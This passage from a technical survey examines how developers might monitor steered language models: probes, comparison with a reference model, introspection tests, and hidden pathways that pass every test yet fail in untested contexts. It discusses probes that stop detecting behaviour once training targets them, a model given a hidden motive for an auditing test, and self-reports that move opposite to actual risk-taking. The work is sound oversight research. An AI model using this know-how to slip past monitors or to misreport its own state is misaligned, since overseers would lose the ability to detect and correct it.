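A probe can also become unreliable if the developer uses it to choose the intervention. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when training pushes a probe's score down, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. Its method therefore keeps refitting the probes as the model changes. A developer who tunes a steering vector until the probes no longer detect the unwanted behaviour should expect the same problem, and should keep at least one probe out of the tuning.

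Some probes detect steering itself instead of any particular behaviour. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell steered activations from unsteered ones, holding the length of the activations constant so that the probes could not rely on size. The probes were very accurate, especially at higher steering strengths, though accuracy dropped in the last few layers. Such a probe might show that someone other than the developer has steered the model. But it would also fire on every request steered with the developer's own vector, harmful or not. The developer would have to find the unusual requests by comparing each one's activations with the range recorded under the same vector before release.

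### Comparing with the reference model on the same tokens

A monitor can run the reference model alongside the steered one instead of correcting a probe for the steering vector. The reference model only processes the customer's prompt and the steered model's reply, whereas in an audit each model writes its own answer. The monitor compares the two models' internal states and predictions at every token.

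Suppose the developer adds αv after layer ℓ. By the running-sum formula for the residual stream, the difference between the two models' activations at a later layer m is

d_m = αv + Σ(o′_k − o_k), summed over layers k = ℓ+1 to m

where o′_k is what layer k adds in the steered model and o_k is what it adds in the reference model. The developer knows αv and can subtract it. The remainder is the later layers' reaction, the part that a same-layer probe can't see. In the toy case with αv = (3, 1), a later difference of (4, −1) leaves (1, −2), so the later layers have added a little warmth and taken away two units of agreement.

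Comparing a modified model with its original has worked offline for changes to weights. Chen, Arditi and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the same prompts, and the shift along each persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the corresponding trait. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had planted.

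Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, use a frozen copy of the base model to monitor a model during reinforcement learning. They identify the directions along which the base model's activations vary most, then track how far training shifts activations along those directions. In successful runs, the shifts were mostly along other directions. Shifts along the monitored directions accompanied falling performance and eventual collapse, so the monitor can give an early warning. The method may be relevant to steering, because Cai and colleagues also found that one fixed vector per layer could reproduce over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. It is still unknown whether the same signal warns of a steering vector's side effects.

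The monitor can also compare the models' predictions for the next token, using the KL divergence

D = Σ p′ log(p′/p)

where p′ is the probability the steered model gives to a token, p is the reference model's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that at the start of a reply the reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. Then D = 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

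That number is not enough to determine whether the change matters. D would also be 0.75 if steering had moved the same probabilities from "Hello" to "Hi", which a developer who wants a friendlier assistant might intend. The divergence measures intended and unintended change together, so the monitor still needs a judge, or a probe applied to the remainder of d_m, to tell them apart.

Averaging over a reply can also hide the important tokens. Once the steered model has written "Sure", the reference model is given a reply that begins with "Sure", so it too will tend to continue helpfully and the divergence will tend to fall. That fits the early peak in divergence that Xiong and colleagues found. If D is 0.75 at the first token and 0.01 at each of the next 299, the average is 0.012, barely above the value for the later tokens. A monitor should therefore record the peak as well as the average.

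*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) measures the divergence on replies written by the reference model, and acknowledges that this misses changes in which texts the steered model produces. A live monitor would avoid this problem because it reads what the steered model wrote.

Monitoring this way takes less compute than running a second model from scratch. Generating a reply takes one pass through the model per token, but *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), which compares versions of a deployed model, gets the probabilities for every token of a finished reply from a single pass. With a steering vector, the monitor can save more compute because the steered and unsteered models are identical up to the steered layer. In a 32-layer model steered after layer 13, it could store the activations at that point and rerun only the other 19 layers. It can also skip the layers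 below a weight edit, but the server must keep the edited layer's original weights in memory.

Even so, no one seems to have published a case of running this comparison on a steered model while it serves real users. Developers and researchers use the divergence before deployment. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats a value of 12 or more as a sign that steering has disrupted the output too much to achieve its purpose. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a limit on the steering strength from a limit on the divergence. For weak steering, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, it quadrupled each time the strength doubled. For the model tested there, a divergence limit of 0.05 would cap the strength at about 16.

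*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) comes closest to a deployment plan. It proposes comparing the probabilities a company serves with those of a reference model to expose undisclosed steering, but acknowledges that many commercial services return only text. The developer doesn't face this obstacle, and checking even a small random sample of replies at run time would supply evidence that is now missing.

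### Steering that watches itself

Some systems read activations during a request to control the steering, which could prevent side effects instead of reporting them. The simplest is conditional steering, which uses a switch to leave most requests unsteered.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to classify requests and steer only the suspicious ones. To limit the harm when the classifier wrongly flags a benign request, the researchers trained the model to keep the divergence between its steered and unsteered outputs small on benign requests before steering it. Their best method prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat model, and helpfulness on benign requests stayed almost the same. However, the method does not check at run time whether steering has worsened the response to a particular benign request.

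Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues proposed along with the Assistant Axis, varies the strength of the push. It sets a floor τ for the projection onto a direction u of length one, and changes the activation only when the projection falls below it:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

With τ = 2, a state with a projection of 1.2 gets a push of 0.8, and a state at 2.5 gets none. A fixed vector would needlessly push the second state too, even though it is already in the normal range. A probe that reads u after the cap always gets a value of at least τ, so the monitor has to read u before the cap is applied. The monitor could also record how often the cap acts and how large its pushes are. A sudden rise in those figures would show that the model was leaving its usual range more often, but not why.

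Closed-loop control goes further and keeps adjusting the strength as the output develops. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a model that moves a simulated robot arm. To make the arm move higher, they measured the gap e between the target height and the actual height at each step, and set the strength to

α = K_P·e + K_I·(sum of all gaps so far) + K_D·(change in the gap)

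Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose their constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.5. If the arm starts 8 cm below its target, with no earlier gap to compare, the strength is 8 + 0.8 = 8.8. When the gap has shrunk to 4 cm, the strength is 4 + 1.2 − 2 = 3.2, so the push eases off before the arm overshoots.

The unsteered robot completed 71.37% of its tasks. Strong steering at a fixed strength cut this to as little as 1.8%, while the PID controller kept it close to the unsteered rate. This is good evidence that constant steering causes some of the damage and that feedback can avoid it. But the controller measured height, not task success, and it protected the task only because it steered less. Babu and colleagues also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both reaching the height and completing the task. The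 success rate rose to 73.88% for height and 76.12% in a similar test with speed. This training could account for the side effect because the researchers had defined it and could measure it in the simulator.

The word "feedback" can also wrongly suggest that a method monitors the model while it runs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the PID formula across a language model's layers rather than across moments in a conversation. The error it corrects is the average gap between two sets of contrasting prompts, computed in advance. The method may produce a better vector, but it does not check live requests for side effects.

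Nearly all of these systems measure the behaviour the developer wants to control. A gate detects harmful requests, a cap limits drift from a persona, and a controller maintains a robot's height. If a vector for friendliness makes a shop's assistant grant refunds it shouldn't, a controller that measures friendliness will register no error. To prevent the refunds, the controller would also need to measure, during the conversation, whether the assistant is following the refund policy. That is harder to measure at every step than a robot's height.

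### Putting activations into words

Every design so far requires the developer to choose what to measure. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that may not. It uses two more copies of the language model. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which rewards descriptions that capture what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this training directly requires the descriptions to be readable or true, but they report that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

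One of Anthropic's uses of the descriptions comes close to finding a side effect. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible, and Anthropic did not have to build a probe for the problem beforehand. In a more controlled test, an automated auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. With the descriptions, and without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

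The descriptions can also contain invented details. In one example, the verbalizer attributed phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. A reader can check such a claim against the text, but not a claim about the model's internal reasoning, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and confirms them by other methods. Steering may make this problem worse, because the verbalizer is trained on ordinary activations and a state such as the toy point (8, 3) lies outside that range. The verbalizer might describe the state badly, or describe only the vector that the developer added. The reconstructor could be a partial safeguard, because a description that leads to a poor reconstruction has probably left something out, but neither publication tests this on steered models.

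The method takes too much compute to monitor all traffic. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. If it writes 300, describing one layer for every token of a 500-token reply would take 150,000 tokens. A developer could use it only on replies already flagged by a check that takes less compute, either a probe or a comparison with the reference model, and only on a few tokens in each reply, starting with those where the two models diverge most. Replies with side effects that trigger neither check would then never reach the verbalizer, unless the developer also sent it a random sample of unflagged replies.

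## The case for asking the model whether it has been altered

Asking the steered model what has changed would take far less compute than running a verbalizer, and even outsiders with only API access could do it. The layers that a steering vector disturbs also produce the model's answers, so the model might detect the change and report it. Confirmation that the model is steered would mainly help customers who suspect undisclosed steering, or a developer looking for steering that someone else has added. A developer who added the vector already knows the model is steered, and needs to learn what the vector has changed in order to find side effects.

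### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The usual test of this idea comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). To make a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey took a Claude model's activation on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activation on the same request about other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added the vector while the model read the question and replied, except in control trials.

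A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread soon starts writing about bread, and either the model or a monitor reading its replies could then infer the steering from the text.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best, but developers normally choose these settings to suit the product, not to make the steering easy to notice. None of the production Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, although with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Success depended on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed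 the injection.

Yes-or-no answers can also mislead, because an injection may push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain checked this in small models with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found a general shift towards "yes" rather than real sensitivity to the injection. Lindsey found no such shift in a similar check on Claude, so a developer would need to repeat the check for each model.

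### Training a model to notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, on 121 concepts not in the training data, detection ranged from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the concept 71.2% of the time. None raised a false alarm on unsteered prompts.

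Their theory of why this should work treats detection as finding a signal in noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is a matrix that describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. A push is easier to detect along a direction in which activations rarely move. Take the toy vector v = (3, 1), and suppose that warmth normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 and agreement with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of each other. At α = 1, the ratio is √(3²/3² + 1²/0.5²) = √5, or about 2.2. Most of it comes from the agreement component, which the developer never intended to add.

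A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch this vector 11% of the time at α = 0.5, 46% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 2. After training, Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly steep rise, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Weak steering can therefore go unnoticed, even if it has side effects.

The trained models recognised particular directions rather than disturbances in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested one model on vectors of equal length built by other methods. It detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity to the training vectors of about 0.7 or higher, but only 1% to 9% of those below 0.3. The training data also taught the models to answer "no" when the vector was random noise, and Gemma did so 94% of the time. The researchers count this answer as correct because a random vector carries no concept. In a safety monitor, the same answer would be a missed detection,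 since Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can make a model answer harmful requests.

The training had large side effects. Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less accuracy, but the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. The training also made models easier to steer. In five models, vectors meant to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before. One reason is that strong steering made the original models write gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

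The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so a developer could avoid most of these drawbacks by switching the adapter on to ask the question and keeping it off when serving customers. But then the model that answers the question is not quite the one that serves customers, and the adapter serves much the same purpose as a probe.

### How a model arrives at its answer

Some models detect injections without special training. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested 500 concepts, mostly on Gemma 3 27B. At their standard settings, Gemma detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms. The false-alarm rate stayed at zero under several wordings of the question, including one that described injections as rare, but rose when the prompt did not mention injections.

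The detection rate varied by concept, from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments, so repeating the question would not help with a vector the model never detects. If every injection instead had a 39% chance of detection, asking five times would catch 92% of them.

The researchers traced detection to two groups of features in the layers after the injection. Gate features push the model towards answering "No", and are most active when nobody has steered it. Hundreds of thousands of evidence features each respond to an injection in a particular direction and suppress the gate features. If they suppress them enough, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default "No".

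To test this account, Macar and colleagues restored the main gate features to their unsteered values while the model was being steered. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the steered gate values into unsteered runs made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates evidently account for much, but not all, of the model's ability to detect steering.

Their experiments also count against the idea that steering simply pushes the model towards answering "yes", at least in this model. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its reverse could not both trigger it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, and steered with the difference between the two concept vectors and with the reverse of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

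Macar and colleagues then found two ways to increase detection. They suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they deleted the refusal direction. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector, added permanently at one layer, to encourage accurate reports. It improved detection by 74.7% on new concepts without causing false alarms, but they don't give a starting rate, so this gain can't be compared directly with the gain from deleting the refusal direction. Where safety depends on the answer, they recommend using a model's report as an additional signal, not as the authority.

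*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in three model families. The researchers altered one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They examined attention heads, which move information between tokens. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported.

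Their results also depended heavily on the answer format. When nothing had been altered, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in 97% of trials if the positions were labeled with letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% if they were labeled with digits in shuffled order. A false-alarm rate measured with one version of the question may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Altered text or altered activations

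Lindsey's test compares steered runs with ordinary ones, so a model can pass it by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations were altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these explanations by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and opened the prompt with a long series of statements that everything is about one concept, such as sushi.

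At first, the models could give only two answers, "injected" or "not injected". Gemma-3-27B never answered "injected" in ordinary trials, but it did so in 48.5% of the trials with altered text, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection.

Next they explained all three kinds of trial and asked the model to choose between them. With one wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

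| What the researchers did | Model chose "nothing" | Model chose "injected thought" | Model chose "altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Added a vector to the activations | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Altered the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When the researchers added a vector, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. The other models and wordings did no better. However, Llama chose one of the two kinds of interference in 78% of the injection trials, compared with 34% of the ordinary trials. Its answers therefore contained some information about whether anything was wrong, but little about the cause.

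Some of the failures in the three-way test may also come from following the task poorly rather than from a lack of self-knowledge. The model could have identified the altered-text trials just by reading the prompt, yet it answered "nothing" in 55% of them. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the two-way test is not evidence of introspection, not that the models lack it. They could not test Claude models because they had no access to the activations.

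For monitoring, the confusion matters most on live traffic, where customers write strange prompts. The developer can rule out unusual text as the cause by asking in a separate conversation with a fixed, ordinary prompt. Conditional steering creates a different problem. A question about steering would probably not activate it, so the unsteered model would truthfully answer that nothing had changed.

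Researchers also disagree about what to call this ability. Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" in the strong sense for reports based on a representation of the model's own internal state. They point out that a model could lack such a representation and still follow a simple rule of reporting an alteration whenever its activations became unusually large. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change itself, rather than on the model's earlier output or a direct translation of the change into an answer. A developer who wants only an alarm could use the simple rule. The disagreement matters more to a developer who hopes that a model that can report an injection can also report other things about itself.

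Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason to doubt that a model can tell when it has been altered. They injected a vector into the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had been altered. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time. But a probe was 98.3% accurate early in training, when the model was still guessing. A probe also reached 37.2% on a network with random weights, where chance is 11.1%. The injection leaves a trace so obvious that finding it requires little access to the rest of the model's computation. The injected vectors were also four times as long as a typical activation, far stronger than most developers would use.

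### Knowing what the steering changed

Suppose a model reported every injection and named the concept correctly. If someone injected Korznikov and colleagues' Portuguese feature, the report "Portuguese" would be accurate but would not include the loss of refusal.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones at essentially chance level (AUROC of about 0.5007), although a probe could find the change in the activations. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an intervention (AUROC of 0.647), so anyone using this method should record the stated confidence as well as the answer. All the interventions were made while the model ran, so the results do not show whether a model could report a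 weight edit or unlearning.

A model can also fail to report steering that has a large effect on its actions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara steered models along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states such as fear and sadness. Forced to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the steered Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when he steered it towards sadness. He separately steered the model during ordinary tasks and asked what had changed. It did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly.

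Instead of asking about injections, a developer could ask about a particular tendency, giving the model a questionnaire before and after steering and comparing the answers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers track behaviour. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured risk-taking with two questionnaires, which the models answered about themselves, and two games in which the models could pursue a larger reward at the risk of losing it. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

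The result depended on how the researchers built the vector:

| Source of the vector | Self-report changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Vectors built from instructions seem to be an exception, because they often changed both. But much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as a preference for larger quantities. After the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect remained. For vectors built from the model's own choices, only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other, so testing behaviour in one setting may not reveal what happens in another.

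Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour. In a simplified case, suppose that b controls a model's risk-taking and r controls its reported appetite for risk, where b and r are unit vectors and b·r = 0. Adding αb raises risk-taking by α but leaves the self-report unchanged, so a questionnaire would miss the change. Adding α(b − r) raises risk-taking by α and lowers the reported appetite for risk by the same amount.

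The researchers built combined vectors of this second kind, which moved the reported and actual levels of risk in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that some of these models had become more cautious when they were in fact taking more risks.

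## Whether a model can be changed without any test showing it

A developer can replace a misleading test, such as a questionnaire that indicates more caution in a model that is taking more risks, but it is harder to know whether good tests are enough. Suppose a developer runs thousands of varied prompts through the steered model and the reference model and finds no unintended difference. Researchers who favour comparing outputs would take this as strong evidence of safety, because they define a side effect as a change in behaviour. Researchers who study activations object that two models can give the same answers on every test while computing them differently, and that this difference may affect the answer to a later request unlike the tests.

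### What makes a change dormant

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, gave this objection a formal definition. Let ψ(h, c) be the output when the model's internal state is h and the context is c, where the context is everything else that affects the output. C is the set of all contexts and C₁ is the part of it that someone has tested. A change δ to the state is dormant if

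ψ(h + δ, c) = ψ(h, c) for every c in C₁, but not for every c in C.

So a change is dormant only relative to a set of tests. The change that makes the shop assistant give wrong deadlines in Portuguese is dormant if the shop tests only in English, and becomes an ordinary side effect once the shop tests in Portuguese. A change that was dormant in every possible context would have no effect on behaviour, so it could not matter to a customer. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether a developer can test enough contexts. Grant and colleagues think covering them all is infeasible.

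### A small network that passes and then fails

Grant and colleagues show how a dormant change can arise in a network small enough to check by hand. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has three internal units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative (a rule called ReLU):

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if any unit is on, and to class B otherwise. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give unit values of (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). The natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which leave every unit at zero.

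The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), an ordinary steering vector for turning B into A. Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and unit values of (0, 0, 0.5). The network now answers A, as intended, but only because u₃, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, has switched on. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects behaviour only under an intervention. The same vector also turns the other B input into A, but through u₁, the unit that natural A inputs use.

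They then add a third class, C, and a context value c. The highest of three scores decides the answer, and A wins a tie with B:

- score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = u₃ + c − 1

| State | Score for A | Score for C | Answer at c = 0.5 | Answer at c = 1 | Answer changes to C above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A input, units (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | c − 1 | A | A | c = 1.25 |
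| Steered B input, units (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | A | C | c = 0.75 |

A developer who tests only contexts below 0.75 sees the right answer every time. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the steered input gives C where a natural A input would give A. (Grant and colleagues state the natural threshold more cautiously, as not below 1.)

A developer who recorded the scores as well as the answers would have noticed a difference earlier, because steering raises the score for C by 0.5 in every context. That is a reason to compare token probabilities as well as text. But another ReLU that kept the score for C from falling below zero would defeat this check too, because the two states would then have identical scores in every context up to 0.5.

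### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" for the gap between the activations an intervention produces and those the model produces naturally. They found it in all three common research methods they tested, including average-difference vectors. Some divergence follows from simple geometry. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

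Much of this divergence may be harmless. If the later layers use only the sum of two numbers, moving the state from (3, 1) to (1, 3) doesn't change what they compute, even if (1, 3) is an unnatural state. In general, a change δ is harmless to a weight matrix W if W(h + δ) = Wh. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, when it switches on a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change. Whether a case counts as harmful depends on what someone wants to claim. A researcher who wants to know how the network normally recognises class A is misled by u₃ in every context. A developer who only needs correct answers is affected only when c lies between 0.75 and 1.25.

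One proposed safeguard is to move each steered state to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In the small network, this moves both steered inputs to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all off, so the network answers B and the steering no longer works. The first input had reached A through the hidden pathway, u₃, but the second had reached it by the normal route. The safeguard removes this legitimate effect along with the hidden pathway because the network answers B at that point, even though it is halfway between two natural A inputs.

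Another safeguard is to record which units switch on for natural inputs and flag any others that switch on under steering. This catches u₃ without undoing anything. It is harder to do in language models because many use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their units are rarely exactly off.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence while training an intervention, by penalising the distance between the activations it produced and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty reduced divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a small artificial task, the penalty cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions worked better on classes left out of training. They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and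 they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows which interventions on a real model work through hidden pathways, so nobody could score a detector for them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding pathways themselves. They used four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, each with two clear possible answers. In one task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeds if it switches the model to the other answer.

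Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore stays at zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model answers them all as before. If an intervention pushes the state far enough along u, the unit switches on and pushes towards one of the answers. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. They could reach half of the directions by overshooting in a natural direction, and the other half only by leaving the range of natural activations.

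They built four versions, which differ in where the planted units send their output:

- silent: through newly added units;
- hijacked: through one neuron the model already uses;
- distributed: through 64 existing neurons;
- in-range: through 128 existing neurons, each of which Liu and Chen kept within its natural range.

They could turn the pathways off, so they knew the right label for every intervention. An intervention that succeeded with the pathways on but failed with them off had produced the right answer by the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

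### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution test

The detector they propose needs no such labels. For each neuron in the later layers, the researchers first record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears:

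HPC = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is the score of the answer the intervention produced minus the score of the other answer. Suppose steering makes the model prefer "she" by 4 points, clamping reduces this to 1, and a typical natural margin is 2. Then HPC is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the unusual activity contributed 1.5 times a typical natural margin. Harmless divergence scores zero because clamping leaves the margin unchanged.

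Among successful interventions, the test identified those that depended on silent, hijacked or distributed pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. This result depends on the pathway pushing individual neurons outside their natural range. For silent pathways, the result is nearly circular, because clamping a unit that is naturally always zero switches it off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. They present these three pathway types as a sanity check and the version that stays in range as the real test.

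An example with two neurons shows why in-range pathways are harder. Suppose each neuron naturally varies between 0 and 1, but the two are never high together, so (1, 1) does not occur. If steering produces (1, 1), both neurons are still within their ranges and clamping changes nothing. Liu and Chen therefore tried a variant that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones, which can correct an unnatural combination. The table gives the AUROC of clamping and of this variant on in-range pathways.

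| Model | Task | Clamping only | Moved towards natural activations, then clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | he/she | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | is/are | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | he/she | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | is/are | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | he/she | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | is/are | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | he/she | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | is/are | 0.63 | 0.85 |

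On the he/she task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector they tried was reliably better than chance.

The distance between a steered activation and natural ones at the same layer was an even worse guide. On the he/she task, two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, because interventions that worked by the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than those that worked by the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary push change the answer, while the normal mechanism needs a larger one. This is a serious objection to monitors that raise an alarm simply because the activation at the steered layer is unusual. Measuring how unusual the later layers were was more informative, scoring 0.57 to 0.94 for the three versions that push neurons out of range.

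Developers who train their steering vectors have more reason to worry than those who use average differences. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find a direction to switch the answer in a model planted with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the he/she task, 81% to 100% of successful switches went through the planted pathways, presumably because these were easier to exploit than the normal mechanism. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

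The test can't yet monitor ordinary use because it needs a choice between two known answers. It also covers neurons at only one token position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. A developer could apply it to the first token of a reply to a harmful request, with "Sorry" and "Sure" as the two answers, but Liu and Chen tested it only on grammar and pronouns.

### Whether steering recreates a natural state

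Planted pathways show what could go wrong, while *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines what successful steering does in unmodified models. If a vector for "translate into Spanish" puts the model into the state it normally enters when translating, the model's behaviour should carry over to new contexts as it normally does. But the vector might produce the same words through a different internal process, in which case tests of those words are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other contexts.

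The researchers first built a case in which an edit clearly changes the model's state. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current position after each move. They then altered the internal record of one position without altering the written text. The models applied the next move to the altered position 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for equivalent edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the models' answers changed to match.

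Next they tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Llama model translate English into Spanish, and another made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the model could not work out the task without help. The researchers compared several ways of helping it on 64 new prompts per model. They scored the benefit of each method on a scale where 1 is the benefit of copying in the activations from a correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

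| Intervention at the chosen layer | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation, at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
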